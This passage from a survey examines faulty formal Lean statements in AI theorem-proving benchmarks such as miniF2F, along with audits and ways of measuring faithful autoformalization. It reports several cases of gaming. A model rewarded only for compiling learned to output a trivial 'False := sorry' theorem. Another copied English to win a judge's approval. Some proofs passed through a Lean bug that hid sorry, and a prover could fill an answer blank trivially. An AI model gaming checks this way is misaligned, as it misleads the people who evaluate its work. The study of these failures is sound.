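A pair of missing brackets can also change a theorem. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition problems. One of them is to show that the product of the factors 1 + 1/2ᵏ, for *k* from 1 to *n*, is less than 5/2. The original formal statement was:

```
(∏ k in Finset.Icc 1 n, 1 + (1 : ℝ) / 2 ^ k) < 5 / 2
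```

In Mathlib a product or sum sign extends only as far as the next plus sign, unless brackets extend it. A smaller example shows the effect:

```
example : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, 1 + 10 = 13 := by simp
example : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range 3, (1 + 10) = 33 := by simp
```

Missing brackets can change the meaning of a formal statement. If a sum of 1 + 10 over three terms is written without brackets, Lean adds three 1s and then 10, which gives 13 instead of 33. In the miniF2F statement, the product likewise covers only the 1 and leaves out the term with 2ᵏ, so the inequality is no longer about the product in the original problem.

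Lean may accept the *k* outside the product even though nothing declares it there. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that Lean's default settings can silently turn an undeclared name into a new variable. Ma gives the example of a statement containing `sin (2 * pi * x)`, where the translator should have written `Real.pi`. Lean then treats `pi` as an arbitrary number, so a claim that the sine of `2 * pi` is 0 would be false, with `pi` = 1 as a counterexample.

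### The right name with the wrong meaning

The earlier definition `IsPrime`, which described odd numbers, was a deliberate mistake. Genuine library definitions can mislead in the same way. A problem in miniF2F gives a real number *r* whose cube root plus the reciprocal of that cube root is 3, and the task is to show that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. The formal version used Mathlib's power function:

```
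theorem algebra_5778 (r : ℝ)
    (h₀ : r^(1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r^(1/3 : ℝ) = 3) :
    r^3 + 1 / r^3 = 5778
```

The claim that ∛*r* + 1/∛*r* = 3 implies *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778 for real *r* is true with the usual real cube root, but false if the cube root is written in Mathlib as `r^(1/3 : ℝ)`. For a negative *r*, Mathlib takes the real part of the principal complex cube root, which is positive and half the size of the usual root. For example, `(-8)^(1/3 : ℝ)` is 1, the real part of 1 + √3*i*, rather than −2. This definition fits the rest of the library, but it gives the formal statement a counterexample. Let *u* = (3 + √5)/2, which satisfies *u* + 1/*u* = 3, and let *r* = −8*u*³, about −143.6. Mathlib's cube root of *r* is then *u*, so the hypothesis holds. But *r* is negative, so *r*³ + 1/*r*³ is negative too and cannot be 5778.

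Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the original statement has a counterexample. They repaired the statement in several ways, for instance by requiring *r* to be nonnegative or by defining the school root explicitly. The AI system Kimina Prover had failed to prove the original statement because it was false, but proved the corrected version.

### An easier problem in place of the real one

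Some formal statements are mathematically sound but leave out the hard part of the problem. A competition problem from 2000 asks for the maximum of *AMC* + *AM* + *MC* + *AC* over nonnegative integers that add up to 12. The answer is 112, at *A* = *M* = *C* = 4. In miniF2F, the formal conclusion was only that the expression is at most 112. This does not establish that 112 is the maximum, since the same statement with 200 in place of 112 would also be a theorem. Similarly, a 1983 IMO problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality occurs, but the original formal version kept only the inequality.

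This kind of substitution has also happened outside benchmarks. Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, solved the formal version of a problem posed by Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, that version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. In problem 480, the formal statement had *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0, which allowed *n* to be 0.

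An easier version need not be weaker in the logical sense. One miniF2F problem defines an operation by *a* \* *b* = *aᵇ* + *bᵃ* and asks for a proof that 2 \* 6 = 100. One edition has replaced it with this:

```
theorem formal_2895 : 2 ^ 6 + 6 ^ 2 = 100 := by norm_num
```

A 1997 IMO problem asks for all pairs of positive integers with a certain property. Its formal version supplies the three pairs and asks only for a proof that there are no others. This is slightly weaker than the original because it omits the check that the three pairs work, but that check is routine arithmetic. The formal version is nearly as good for someone who wants to know the mathematical facts, but it doesn't test whether an AI prover can find the pairs, which was part of the original problem.

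### When the ordinary sentence has several meanings

So far the intended claim *I* has been treated as one definite claim, but ordinary mathematical language often leaves details open, usually without harm. For example, "The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*²" does not specify whether to count the terms from 0 or from 1, but a careful formalization expresses the same fact either way.

Ma lists six formal readings of the integral of f from *a* to *b*. It can mean a Riemann integral, which cuts the horizontal axis into thin strips, or a Lebesgue integral, which measures the area by height. It can also mean an oriented integral, whose sign changes when the endpoints are swapped, or an integral over a set of points. The last two readings are the function obtained by varying the upper limit and the relation between f and a function whose derivative is f.

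These readings can disagree about whether a claim is true. Consider the claim that the integral of sin *x*/*x* from 1 to infinity exists. It has two natural formal versions:

```
∃ s : ℝ, Tendsto (fun b : ℝ => ∫ x in (1:ℝ)..b, Real.sin x / x)
  atTop (𝓝 s)

IntegrableOn (fun x : ℝ => Real.sin x / x) (Set.Ici 1)
```

For sin *x*/*x* on the half-line from 1, the version with `Tendsto` means that the integral from 1 to *b* approaches some number *s* as *b* grows. This is true because the positive and negative humps of the curve increasingly cancel. The version with `IntegrableOn` means that the function has a Lebesgue integral on the whole half-line, which requires the total area of the humps to be finite when all count as positive. That total is infinite, so this version is false. Mathlib gives the integral of a non-integrable function the value 0, so Lean can prove that the Lebesgue integral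 of sin *x*/*x* over the half-line equals 0, while the limit *s* is about 0.62.

Mathlib has no separate definition for the indefinite integral taught in calculus, the one with "+ C". One benchmark item nevertheless had an integral sign without limits on the left of an equation and a formula ending in "+ C" on the right. Lean interprets the left side as the integral over the whole real line, which is a single number. C is undeclared and can be any number, so the equation is false for all but at most one value of C.

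For a claim like the one about sin *x*/*x*, whether F is equivalent to I is undetermined until somebody settles what I is. Mohammad and Sheikh allow for several acceptable formal versions but require F to be equivalent to nearly all of them. If competent mathematicians were evenly split between reading the integral as a limit and as a Lebesgue integral, no formal statement would meet that standard. The surrounding text usually shows which one the author meant. If it doesn't, whoever formalizes the claim has to ask the author or choose.

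## Errors found in the benchmarks used to test AI provers

Most of the faulty statements above come from benchmarks. Each benchmark problem has both an ordinary-language text and a formal statement, so a reader can compare the two and count the mismatches. The errors matter because developers cite benchmark scores as evidence of how well their systems prove theorems.

### What the benchmarks contain

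Researchers at OpenAI released miniF2F in 2021. It has 488 problems, half for testing and half for validation, which means that developers may tune their systems on them. The other benchmarks in this section vary widely in size and level:

| Benchmark | Problems | Where the problems come from |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | School exercises and competitions |
| ProofNet | 371 | Undergraduate textbooks |
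| PutnamBench | 672 | The Putnam competition for undergraduates |
| FormalMath | 5,560 | Olympiads and undergraduate courses |
| CombiBench | 100 | Combinatorics |
| ProverBench | 325 | Textbooks, tutorials and 15 recent competition problems |

People wrote the formal statements in miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench by hand. Lean Workbook is a larger collection that developers use mainly for training. According to *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), its makers took contest problems from an online forum, translated them with a model they had trained themselves, and filtered the output down to 25,200 pairs of problems and translations. Errors in training data do not distort a score directly, but Ospanov and colleagues warn that mismatched pairs may make a model less accurate.

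To score a prover, testers give it each formal statement with the proof left blank. The prover makes a fixed number of attempts, for example 32, and solves the problem if Lean accepts any of them. The score is the share of problems solved. Scoring doesn't use the ordinary-language text, so proving a misformalization counts as much as proving a faithful statement.

### Reading miniF2F problem by problem

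Ospanov and colleagues compared the formal statements in miniF2F with the problem texts, and the texts with the original competition problems. They found errors in about 40% of the 488 formal statements. They changed more than 300, because they also undid simplifications that were not strictly errors.

Sixteen statements were impossible to prove, 13 of them in the test half. The sixteen include the product with missing brackets and the cube-root problem described earlier. Many more were provable but too easy. The team labelled 88 problems "simplified" and 81 "excessively simplified", together about a third of the benchmark.

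One of the simplified problems comes from the 1990 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). It asks for the positive solution of

1/(*x*² − 10*x* − 29) + 1/(*x*² − 10*x* − 45) − 2/(*x*² − 10*x* − 69) = 0,

which is 13. The formal version added three hypotheses, one for each denominator, saying that it is not zero. Contestants had no such help, and the theorem doesn't need it. Lean sets 1/0 to 0, so without the hypotheses the theorem also covers values of *x* that make a denominator vanish, but none of those values satisfies the equation. A prover now has to work that out for itself.

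The label "excessively simplified" is more open to dispute. One such problem asks for the distance between the two points where the parabola *y* = *x*² meets the line *x* + *y* = 1. The old version named the four coordinates, listed the equations they satisfy, and asked for a proof that the distance formula gives √10. The new version defines the parabola and the line as sets of points in the plane and asks for the distance between the two members of their intersection. The two versions are nearly equivalent, but the new one leaves more of the work to the prover, because the old one is what a mathematician would write as the first line of a solution.

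The team released two corrected editions of miniF2F. miniF2F-v2s adds the answer to the problem text and keeps it in the formal statement. miniF2F-v2c restores problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the American Mathematics Competitions to their original form, so the prover has to find the answer or pick it from a list of options.

The corrections introduced at least one new mismatch. A multiple-choice question from 2021 has the answer 2, and its other options include 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The formal version in v2c, as printed in the paper, has the options 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. It is still a theorem because 2 is on both lists, but it does not match the question contestants saw.

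### How errors raise and lower a score

An unprovable statement lowers a prover's score if the prover would have solved the correct version. The original miniF2F test set has 13 unprovable problems out of 244, so a sound prover can score at most 94.7% on it. A higher score would suggest that something was wrong with the checking.

To measure how faulty problems affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 provably faulty problems from four benchmarks by hand and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Most of the corrected problems were still too hard for these fairly small models, so the faults accounted for only a few of their failures.

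A statement that is weaker than the intended claim, or that gives away part of the solution, has the opposite effect. The results of Ospanov and colleagues on the 244 test problems show both. The last two columns give the number of problems solved in two groups, the 13 that had been unprovable and the 45 that had been excessively simplified:

| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c | Of the 13, after repair | Of the 45, before and after |
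|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% | 4 | 21, then 10 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% | 4 | 33, then 13 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 5 | 33, then 24 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% | 5 | 37, then 27 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% | 8 | 42, then 36 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved about 179 problems in the original benchmark and 166 in v2s. It gained five from the repaired statements but lost ten from the excessively simplified group, seven more from the 40 test problems labelled simplified, and one elsewhere. The errors had therefore deflated the original score by five and inflated it by about 17. If these two effects had been equal, correcting the errors would not have changed the total.

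The three groups account for only two of the roughly 19 problems that Goedel-Prover-V2 lost. The other losses must be due to smaller edits to other problems or to chance, since a prover's attempts vary from run to run. The corrections changed scores but did not change the ranking of the five provers.

Errors in ProofNet also seem to raise provers' scores more than they lower them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report, without giving figures, that provers do worse on ProofNet#, a human-corrected version, than on the original.

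### From the problem text to the proof

Olympiad contestants get problems in words. An AI system that competes on the same terms and has Lean check its answers must translate each problem into Lean and then prove the translation. Published results suggested that systems were good at both steps. Herald, an autoformalization (translation) model, had a reported accuracy of 97% on miniF2F, and the best provers in the comparison solved about 69%. If the errors were independent, a system combining the two would solve about 67%.

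Ospanov and colleagues reported that an autoformalizer and a prover together scored about 36% at best. They let the autoformalizer make up to 128 translations of each problem, gave the prover a translation that compiled, and had people compare the theorem it proved with the original competition problem. A proof of an oversimplified problem earned no credit, as at an olympiad.

Part of the drop arose because a language model had judged the translations to be 97% correct, while Lean experts who read the same translations accepted about 66%. But a better translator, the Kimina autoformalizer, had a similar drop. Together with a Kimina prover, it produced accepted proofs for 60.2% of the test problems, but the figure fell to 35.2% once excessively simplified problems were excluded. On v2s, the same two models scored 62.3% before this exclusion and 58.6% after it. The gap shrank from 25 points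 to less than four although neither model had changed. Most of the original gap therefore came from the benchmark, whose texts were often incomplete or already reworded to fit a simplified formal statement.

The paper's abstract describes an improvement from 40% to 70%, but these figures seem to belong to different provers. In the detailed results, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 40.2% on the original benchmark, and Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 69.7% on v2s. Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 49.2% on the original, so its own gain was about 20 points, not 30. On v2c, where it also had to find the answers, it scored 61.5%.

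### Searching for errors by program

Reading every problem is slow, and few benchmarks have been checked this way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues instead wrote Lean programs that search for suspicious patterns, and ran them on miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. People have ported, corrected and repackaged these benchmarks, so the audit covered 13 releases with 10,318 entries, many of them copies of the same problem.

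Most of the programs search for operations where Lean's default values may cause problems. When a statement contains *a*/*b*, the program uses simple tactics to try to prove from the hypotheses that *b* is not 0. A hypothesis such as 0 < *b* is enough. If the attempt fails, the program reports a finding. Similar checks cover subtraction of natural numbers, where the program tries to prove *b* ≤ *a*, and square roots and logarithms, where it tries to prove that the arguments lie in the usual domains. The audit produced 4,833 findings, of which 1,518 were about division by zero and 796 about natural subtraction.

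Each finding is only a reason to check the statement. The tactics may fail to prove a condition that does follow from the hypotheses, and even if the condition doesn't follow, the theorem may still say what was intended. The corrected AIME problem above has three denominators that no hypothesis guarantees to be nonzero, so a program of this kind would probably flag it, although the statement is sound. The team labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged that 42 concerned operations with no protecting condition and 13 were false alarms.

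A certified fault comes with evidence that Lean can check. One program tries small numbers, such as the integers from −10 to 10, to find a counterexample, which would prove the formal statement false. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which would prove the statement vacuous. Of the 4,833 findings, 398 are certified in this sense or count as certified in the audit.

Of the 398 certified faults, 199 are axioms that ProverBench's problem files declare, and a declared axiom is not necessarily false. One example in the paper is the axiom that if *a* > −1, then −*a*/(1 + *a*) > −1, which is true because *a*/(1 + *a*) is then less than 1. Declaring such an axiom is bad practice because a prover can cite it instead of proving it, but it doesn't make the problem wrong. Of the other 199 faults, 79 are counterexamples. FormalMath has 141 of these 199, which affect at most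 2.5% of its problems.

The results for different editions of miniF2F show how little the number of findings says about quality:

| Edition | Problems | Findings | Certified faults | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiyu Yang's Lean 4 port, November 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 | 5 |
| The same port, later | 488 | 135 | 6 | 0 |
| Kimina edition, test half only | 244 | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmonic edition | 485 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
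| miniF2F-v2s | 488 | 181 | 8 | 3 |
| miniF2F-v2c | 488 | 193 | 8 | 3 |

As Yang's port improved, its findings rose from 79 to 135 while its certified faults fell from 13 to 6. The two v2 editions have the most findings, perhaps because the faithful versions contain more of the original divisions and roots.

The counterexamples in the v2 editions are harder to explain, because Ospanov and colleagues say they have formal proofs of all the problems in those editions, and a theorem with a valid proof cannot have a counterexample. Either the files the two teams examined differ, or some of the certificates concern something other than the theorem as a whole, but neither paper establishes which.

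The audit does not claim to give an error rate for any benchmark. The faults it certifies do not include statements that are true but differ in meaning from the original problem. For example, a 1981 IMO problem defines a function *f* step by step and asks for the value of *f*(4, 1981). The miniF2F version asks only for a proof of the rule that leads from *f*(4, *y*) to *f*(4, *y* + 1). A search for counterexamples or contradictions would not flag this. To find such cases, the team asked language models to compare the statements with the problem texts, using 92 problems with reliable labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the statements it flagged had errors.

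### Faults outside the formal statement

Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort faults by where they arise and how to repair them. Repairing an unfaithful statement requires careful reading. Other faults come from how testers accept proofs or how the benchmark is maintained, and better translation would not remove them.

The tactic `apply?` searches Mathlib for a theorem that fits the current goal. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, it could fill a gap with a hidden `sorry`. If the proof also contained a particular kind of error, Lean stopped before passing the theorem to the kernel, and printed neither the error nor the usual warning about `sorry`. A test program that looked only for such messages would count the problem as solved. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench, depended on this behavior, so the kernel never checked them.

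Some problems are wrong before anyone formalizes them. ProverBench includes the claim that the integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* satisfy *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. For *n* = 1 this gives *x* = 2 and *u* = 1, so *y* = 5, and the two sides of the equation are 28 and 40. The source had swapped *x* and *u*. The correct values, *x* = 1 and *u* = 2, give *y* = 4, and both sides are 16. The formal version also omits the definition of *u*.

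*Beyond Compilation* (2026), a test of machine translation, also lists 18 of its own statements as flawed, several because the source sentence was false as written. Two fail when one factor of a product of spaces is empty, the same oversight as in the extreme value theorem. Leaving out all 18 changed the main result for Kimina Prover from 6.5 to 7.0 points and for Goedel Prover from 14.5 to 14.4, so known errors do not always affect results much.

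### Audits of other benchmarks

How many errors an audit finds depends on how strict it is. For *ReForm* (2025), two experts checked formal statements from miniF2F and ProofNet against the problem texts, and a third settled disagreements. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, rechecked 300 of these statements, 150 of which the experts had judged consistent. Using a single criterion, they reclassified 56 of those 150 as inconsistent and none of the other 150 as consistent. Some of the 56 may be real errors that the experts missed, and others may be differences that the experts noticed but thought harmless.

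*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) identifies at least three IMO problems in miniF2F whose formal statements are weaker than the originals or do not match them, and reports no similar faults in the developers' own benchmark, MathOlympiadBench. The developers had an interest in that comparison, but the audit of miniF2F as a whole makes the reported faults in miniF2F credible.

Benchmarks of research problems are harder to get right because fewer people know what each statement should say. Formal Conjectures is an open collection of such statements in Lean. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations in it. Its maintainers occasionally run AI provers on the collection. A run may solve a problem or show that its statement needs revising.

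One of the errors was in a version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous open problem about spaces that resemble the four-dimensional sphere. *h1* (2026) reports that this version omitted the hypothesis that the space is Hausdorff, meaning that any two of its points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Topologists assume this without saying so. Without it, some strange spaces make the statement false, so a prover that refuted it would have seemed to settle the conjecture. The condition has since been added, along with a Lean counterexample to the old version.

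*h1* also deals with a problem that affects benchmarks like miniF2F-v2c, in which the prover supplies the answer. The 1997 IMO problem there has a blank for the set of solutions:

```
abbrev imo_1997_p5_solution : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := sorry

theorem imo_1997_p5 (x y : ℕ) (h₀ : 1 ≤ x ∧ 1 ≤ y) :
    x ^ y ^ 2 = y ^ x ↔ (x, y) ∈ imo_1997_p5_solution := by
  sorry
```

The intended answer is a list of three pairs. A prover could instead fill the blank with "the set of all pairs for which the equation holds". The theorem then becomes "the equation holds exactly when it holds", which has a one-step proof. Putting the answer into the statement prevents this but makes the problem easier. *h1* does not count such outputs as solutions. It fixes the answer in advance or asks for an object with stated properties, and drops the problem if either change would remove the mathematical question.

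Provers are now strong enough to do some of the auditing. Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) describe Maestro, a system that can return a Lean-checked refutation when it concludes that a target is false. It proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, so two unprovable statements would account for most of its failures.

### Which version a score refers to

Corrections reach users unevenly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues name five widely used versions of miniF2F besides v2s and v2c, and complain that papers often do not specify which one they used. The differences can be large. A 1962 IMO problem asks which real numbers satisfy an inequality between square roots. In the older versions the inequality is √(3 − *x*) − √(*x* + 1) > 1/2, and the solutions run from −1 up to 1 − √31/8, about 0.30. Harmonic's edition takes the square root of the whole left side, so the solutions run up to 1 − √127/32,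 about 0.65. Both statements are theorems, but a proof of one does not prove the other.

No single corrected edition has replaced the others. Zhao and colleagues tested their proof engine on ProofNet#, while Huang and colleagues used the versions of miniF2F and ProofNet that came with an earlier prover.

A benchmark's statements can also change meaning without being edited, because Mathlib's definitions change. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore want every release to name the versions of Lean and Mathlib it was written for. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of 200 research problems, does this. Its makers also ran automatic attempts to prove or refute each statement, including attempts with a deliberately wrong answer filled in, and none succeeded. For 50 problems that already had solutions, they also proved the formal statement using public Lean proofs or recomputed certificates. This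 shows those 50 statements are provable, but a statement that is too weak would pass the same test.

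## Translating statements by machine and measuring whether the translation is faithful

People wrote the statements in miniF2F by hand and made errors in about 40% of them. Checking a claim that is not already in a benchmark or in Mathlib requires a new formal statement, and AI systems increasingly write these.

### How a system translates a statement

The simplest method is to ask a language model to translate the English sentence into a Lean theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model often gets a library name, a type or the syntax wrong. *Beyond Compilation* tested this method with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks, and only 24% of the results compiled.

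Better systems let the model use tools and revise its draft. The agent in *Beyond Compilation* has GPT-5.2 in charge and three tools at its disposal:

- **Drafting.** Herald, the translation model mentioned earlier, supplies a first version.
- **Lookup.** The commands `#check` and `#print` return the type and definition of a Mathlib name, and the agent can also search the web.
- **Compiler feedback.** Lean tries to compile the statement and returns its error messages, which the agent uses to revise it.

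The agent can repeat this loop several times. Other systems produce many independent translations and keep one that compiles. Huang and colleagues trained a small model whose accuracy on textbook problems, as judged by another model, rose from 9.6% with one attempt to 33.6% with 16 attempts.

One of the 227 statements is that a nonempty set G of real *n* × *n* matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's translation amounts to this:

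```
theorem one_mem {n : ℕ} (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    (1 : Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ) ∈ G := by sorry
```

The formal statement compiles and follows the English almost word for word. But Mathlib defines `A⁻¹` as 0 when the matrix `A` has no inverse, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every hypothesis and does not contain the identity. The textbook assumed without saying so that the matrices were invertible.

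### What compiler feedback adds

To find out what each tool contributes, the team ran the agent with every combination of the three. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. Five of the eight combinations show the pattern:

| Tools | Compiled | Accepted | Accepted share of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
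| None | 23.8% | 19.8% | 83% |
| Lookup | 48.0% | 35.2% | 73% |
| Feedback | 89.4% | 56.0% | 63% |
| Feedback and lookup | 83.3% | 58.1% | 70% |
| All three | 87.2% | 57.7% | 66% |

Compiler feedback raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127, more than any other tool did. The number that compiled but were rejected by the judges also rose, from 9 to 76. Averaged over the other settings, feedback added 49 percentage points to the compile rate, and 22 of those points came from translations that the judges rejected.

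Lean's error messages concern only whether the code is well formed, so a revision can remove an error even if it changes the statement's meaning. For example, one statement says that a function g has a logarithm on a region exactly when g is never zero there and maps every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. In the agent's version, the second condition required only that some loop can shrink this way. A loop that stays at one point meets this requirement, so the condition holds for every g.

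Differences between the settings with feedback are small and unstable. When the team added lookup to feedback, 30 statements became acceptable and 25 others became unacceptable.

### The share that compiles

The compile rate is the number of translations that Lean accepts, with the proof left blank, divided by the number of statements. It is cheap and exact, and it says nothing about meaning. Huang and colleagues showed how badly it can fail by training a model with compilation as the only reward. The model learned to answer with one short theorem whatever the problem was:

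```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

Every output compiled, but a language model judged none of them consistent with the problem. When the team instead rewarded only the judge's approval, the model being trained learned to copy English sentences into its output. The judge passed 75% of these outputs, but only 0.3% compiled.

The gap between the compile rate and the acceptance rate can also mislead, because a system that seldom produces valid code has few chances to produce valid code with the wrong meaning. Gemini-2.5-Pro, given one attempt and no tools, had a gap of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 29.5 for the agent with all three tools. But 27% of Gemini's translations were acceptable, compared with 58% of the agent's.

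### A language model as judge

The commonest measure of meaning is a second language model that reads the English and the Lean side by side. In *Beyond Compilation* the rule is that a translation *y* of a statement *x* counts as faithful if

*y* compiles, and GPT-5.2's grade of (*x*, *y*) ≥ 9, and Gemini's grade of (*x*, *y*) ≥ 9.

The team tested the rule on 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle. Three people read the translations without seeing the judges' verdicts, and the rule agreed with the majority of readers on 54. The readers judged 44 of the 46 translations that the rule accepted to be faithful, but they also thought three of the seven that compiled and were rejected were faithful. Adding Gemini as a second judge made little difference, since it also passed 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 passed. The team notes that different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

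Rejections by a judge mean less as translators improve. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the compiling translations are wrong, that the judge rejects a fraction *f* of the right ones, and that it accepts a fraction *m* of the wrong ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

For example, a judge might reject 10% of correct translations and accept 10% of wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are wrong, it rejects 270 of them and 70 correct ones, so 79% of the translations it rejects are wrong. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of them and 99 correct ones, so only 8% of the translations it rejects are wrong.

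Something similar happened with two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Without any tools, they produced code that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements. The judge, GPT-5.2, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from each model, compared with 21% for its own unaided translations. Two other AI reviewers, one of them Opus 5.5 itself with access to Lean, examined the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and classed only four as translation errors. The same procedure had found 47 of 57 older errors that people had identified, so it probably missed few. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had given different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent, which is independent evidence against its grading.

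These results are much better than the agent's, but they don't give the new models' error rate. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the textbooks are public, so the statements may have been in the models' training data.

Weaker judges tend instead to accept too many translations. Huang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which passed 50.4% of a sample of compiling translations, while people passed 38.8%. The more wrong translations a judge checks, the more likely it is to accept one. If it rejects a wrong translation with probability *s*, it rejects *k* independent wrong ones with probability *sᵏ*. For this judge, *s* was 92% on miniF2F and 80% on ProofNet, so its chance of rejecting eight independent wrong translations was 52% and 16%, respectively. The actual decline may be slower because one model's wrong translations of the same sentence resemble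 each other. The team nevertheless stopped using the judge to choose among attempts and sent it only the first translation that compiled.

### Translating back into English

In back-translation, a model is given only the formal statement and writes it out in English, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. The score measures how similar the two English texts are, and the formal statement fails if it scores below a threshold.

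Mohammad and Sheikh compared this with other methods on a collection in which rule-based edits had altered many of the formal statements, for example by swapping two quantifiers or deleting a hypothesis. With thresholds that raised false alarms on 3% of the faithful statements, back-translation caught 59% of the altered ones and a language model as judge caught 63%. A check that the statement compiled caught 11%. (The abstract gives 41% for compilation, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to a check of whether Lean could prove the statement.)

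Back-translation adds a translation that may also be wrong. A model would naturally render `deriv f 0 = 0` as "the derivative of f at 0 is 0", which matches the intended sentence, even though the formal version is also true of functions with no derivative at 0. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes the general point that someone has to establish that the new English text is faithful to the formal one and agrees with the original, which is the same problem in the other direction.

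### Proving the translation equivalent to a reference

If a trusted formal statement G of the same claim exists, Lean can compare a translation F with it. The test BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) counts F as correct if Lean accepts a proof of G from F and a proof of F from G, and each proof uses the statement it starts from. Any two true statements imply each other, so without the last condition a prover could ignore F and simply prove G.

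Passing BEq is strong evidence that F and G say the same thing, but a failure may mean only that the search ended without finding a proof. *Beyond Compilation* used BEq to compare 40 reference translations, each confirmed by an expert, with 183 other translations of the same statements, all of which the judges had accepted. BEq established equivalence for 113 of the 183. These included all 46 that were identical to the reference after trivial rewriting, but only 67 of the 137 that expressed the claim differently, which are the cases where a test is most useful.

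Errors in the reference can also make the verdict wrong. For example, the original miniF2F statement of the cube-root problem described earlier was false, so a correct translation could not be proved equivalent to it, while a translation with the same mistake would pass. References are available for textbook exercises but usually not for new theorems, so most recent work looks for measures that don't need them.

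### Testing what follows from the translation

Mohammad and Sheikh propose a measure of faithfulness called bidirectional provability fingerprinting, which tests a Lean translation F of an English sentence N. A language model writes up to 32 probes, which are simpler statements that should or should not follow from N, and translates them into Lean. For each probe P, Lean's automatic tactics have 30 seconds to determine whether F implies P. The full method also tests whether P implies F, because a translation that is too strong still implies every probe that should follow from N.

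Some probes target particular mistakes. A program alters N in a fixed way, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and the language model searches for a probe that distinguishes N from the altered version. For the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous, one probe is about 1/*x* on the open interval from 0 to 1, where the function is continuous but not uniformly continuous. This probe exposed a translation that had omitted the word "closed".

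The score is

E(F, N) = 1 − (total weight of probes with an unexpected result) / (total weight of all probes).

The method accepts a translation that scores at least 0.93, rejects one that scores below 0.78 and sends the rest to a person. With 32 equally weighted probes, it accepts a translation with up to two unexpected results and rejects one with eight or more.

At the same false-alarm rate as before, this method caught 90% of the altered statements, while the judge caught 63%. It did worst on changes to the types of numbers and other objects, catching 66% of them. It also agreed more closely than the judge did with the labels two experts had given to 384 real machine translations.

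A good score is weaker than the certification of faithfulness that Mohammad and Sheikh speak of. A language model, not Lean, supplies the expected result for each probe. If N is a true theorem, every probe that follows from it is also true, so Lean can never refute one. A true but weaker F then loses points only when the tactics fail to prove a probe within 30 seconds, and a faithful F may lose points the same way. Of the false alarms on the real translations, 63% came from these unfinished searches.

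The method can also pass a false statement. One source sentence was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. In other words, a structure-preserving map between groups sends different elements to different elements if it sends only the identity to the identity. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which need not have inverses, and this made the statement false. For example, adding the two entries of a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh describe the change as a difference of convention that no probe could detect, but a false statement implies everything, so a well-chosen probe should have detected the error.

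Mohammad and Sheikh also report that 19% of a leading system's translations in graduate-level analysis drifted in meaning. This figure is only a rough indication, because it comes from a pilot study and the paper names neither the system nor the size of the analysis sample. It is of the same order as other figures, such as the 27% in *Beyond Compilation*, where readers confirmed errors in 54 of the agent's 198 compiling translations. Mohammad and Sheikh cut the drift rate in their own translations from 19.4% to 10.3% by choosing the best-scoring of four translations and sending poor ones back with a failed probe as a hint.

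### Expert reading

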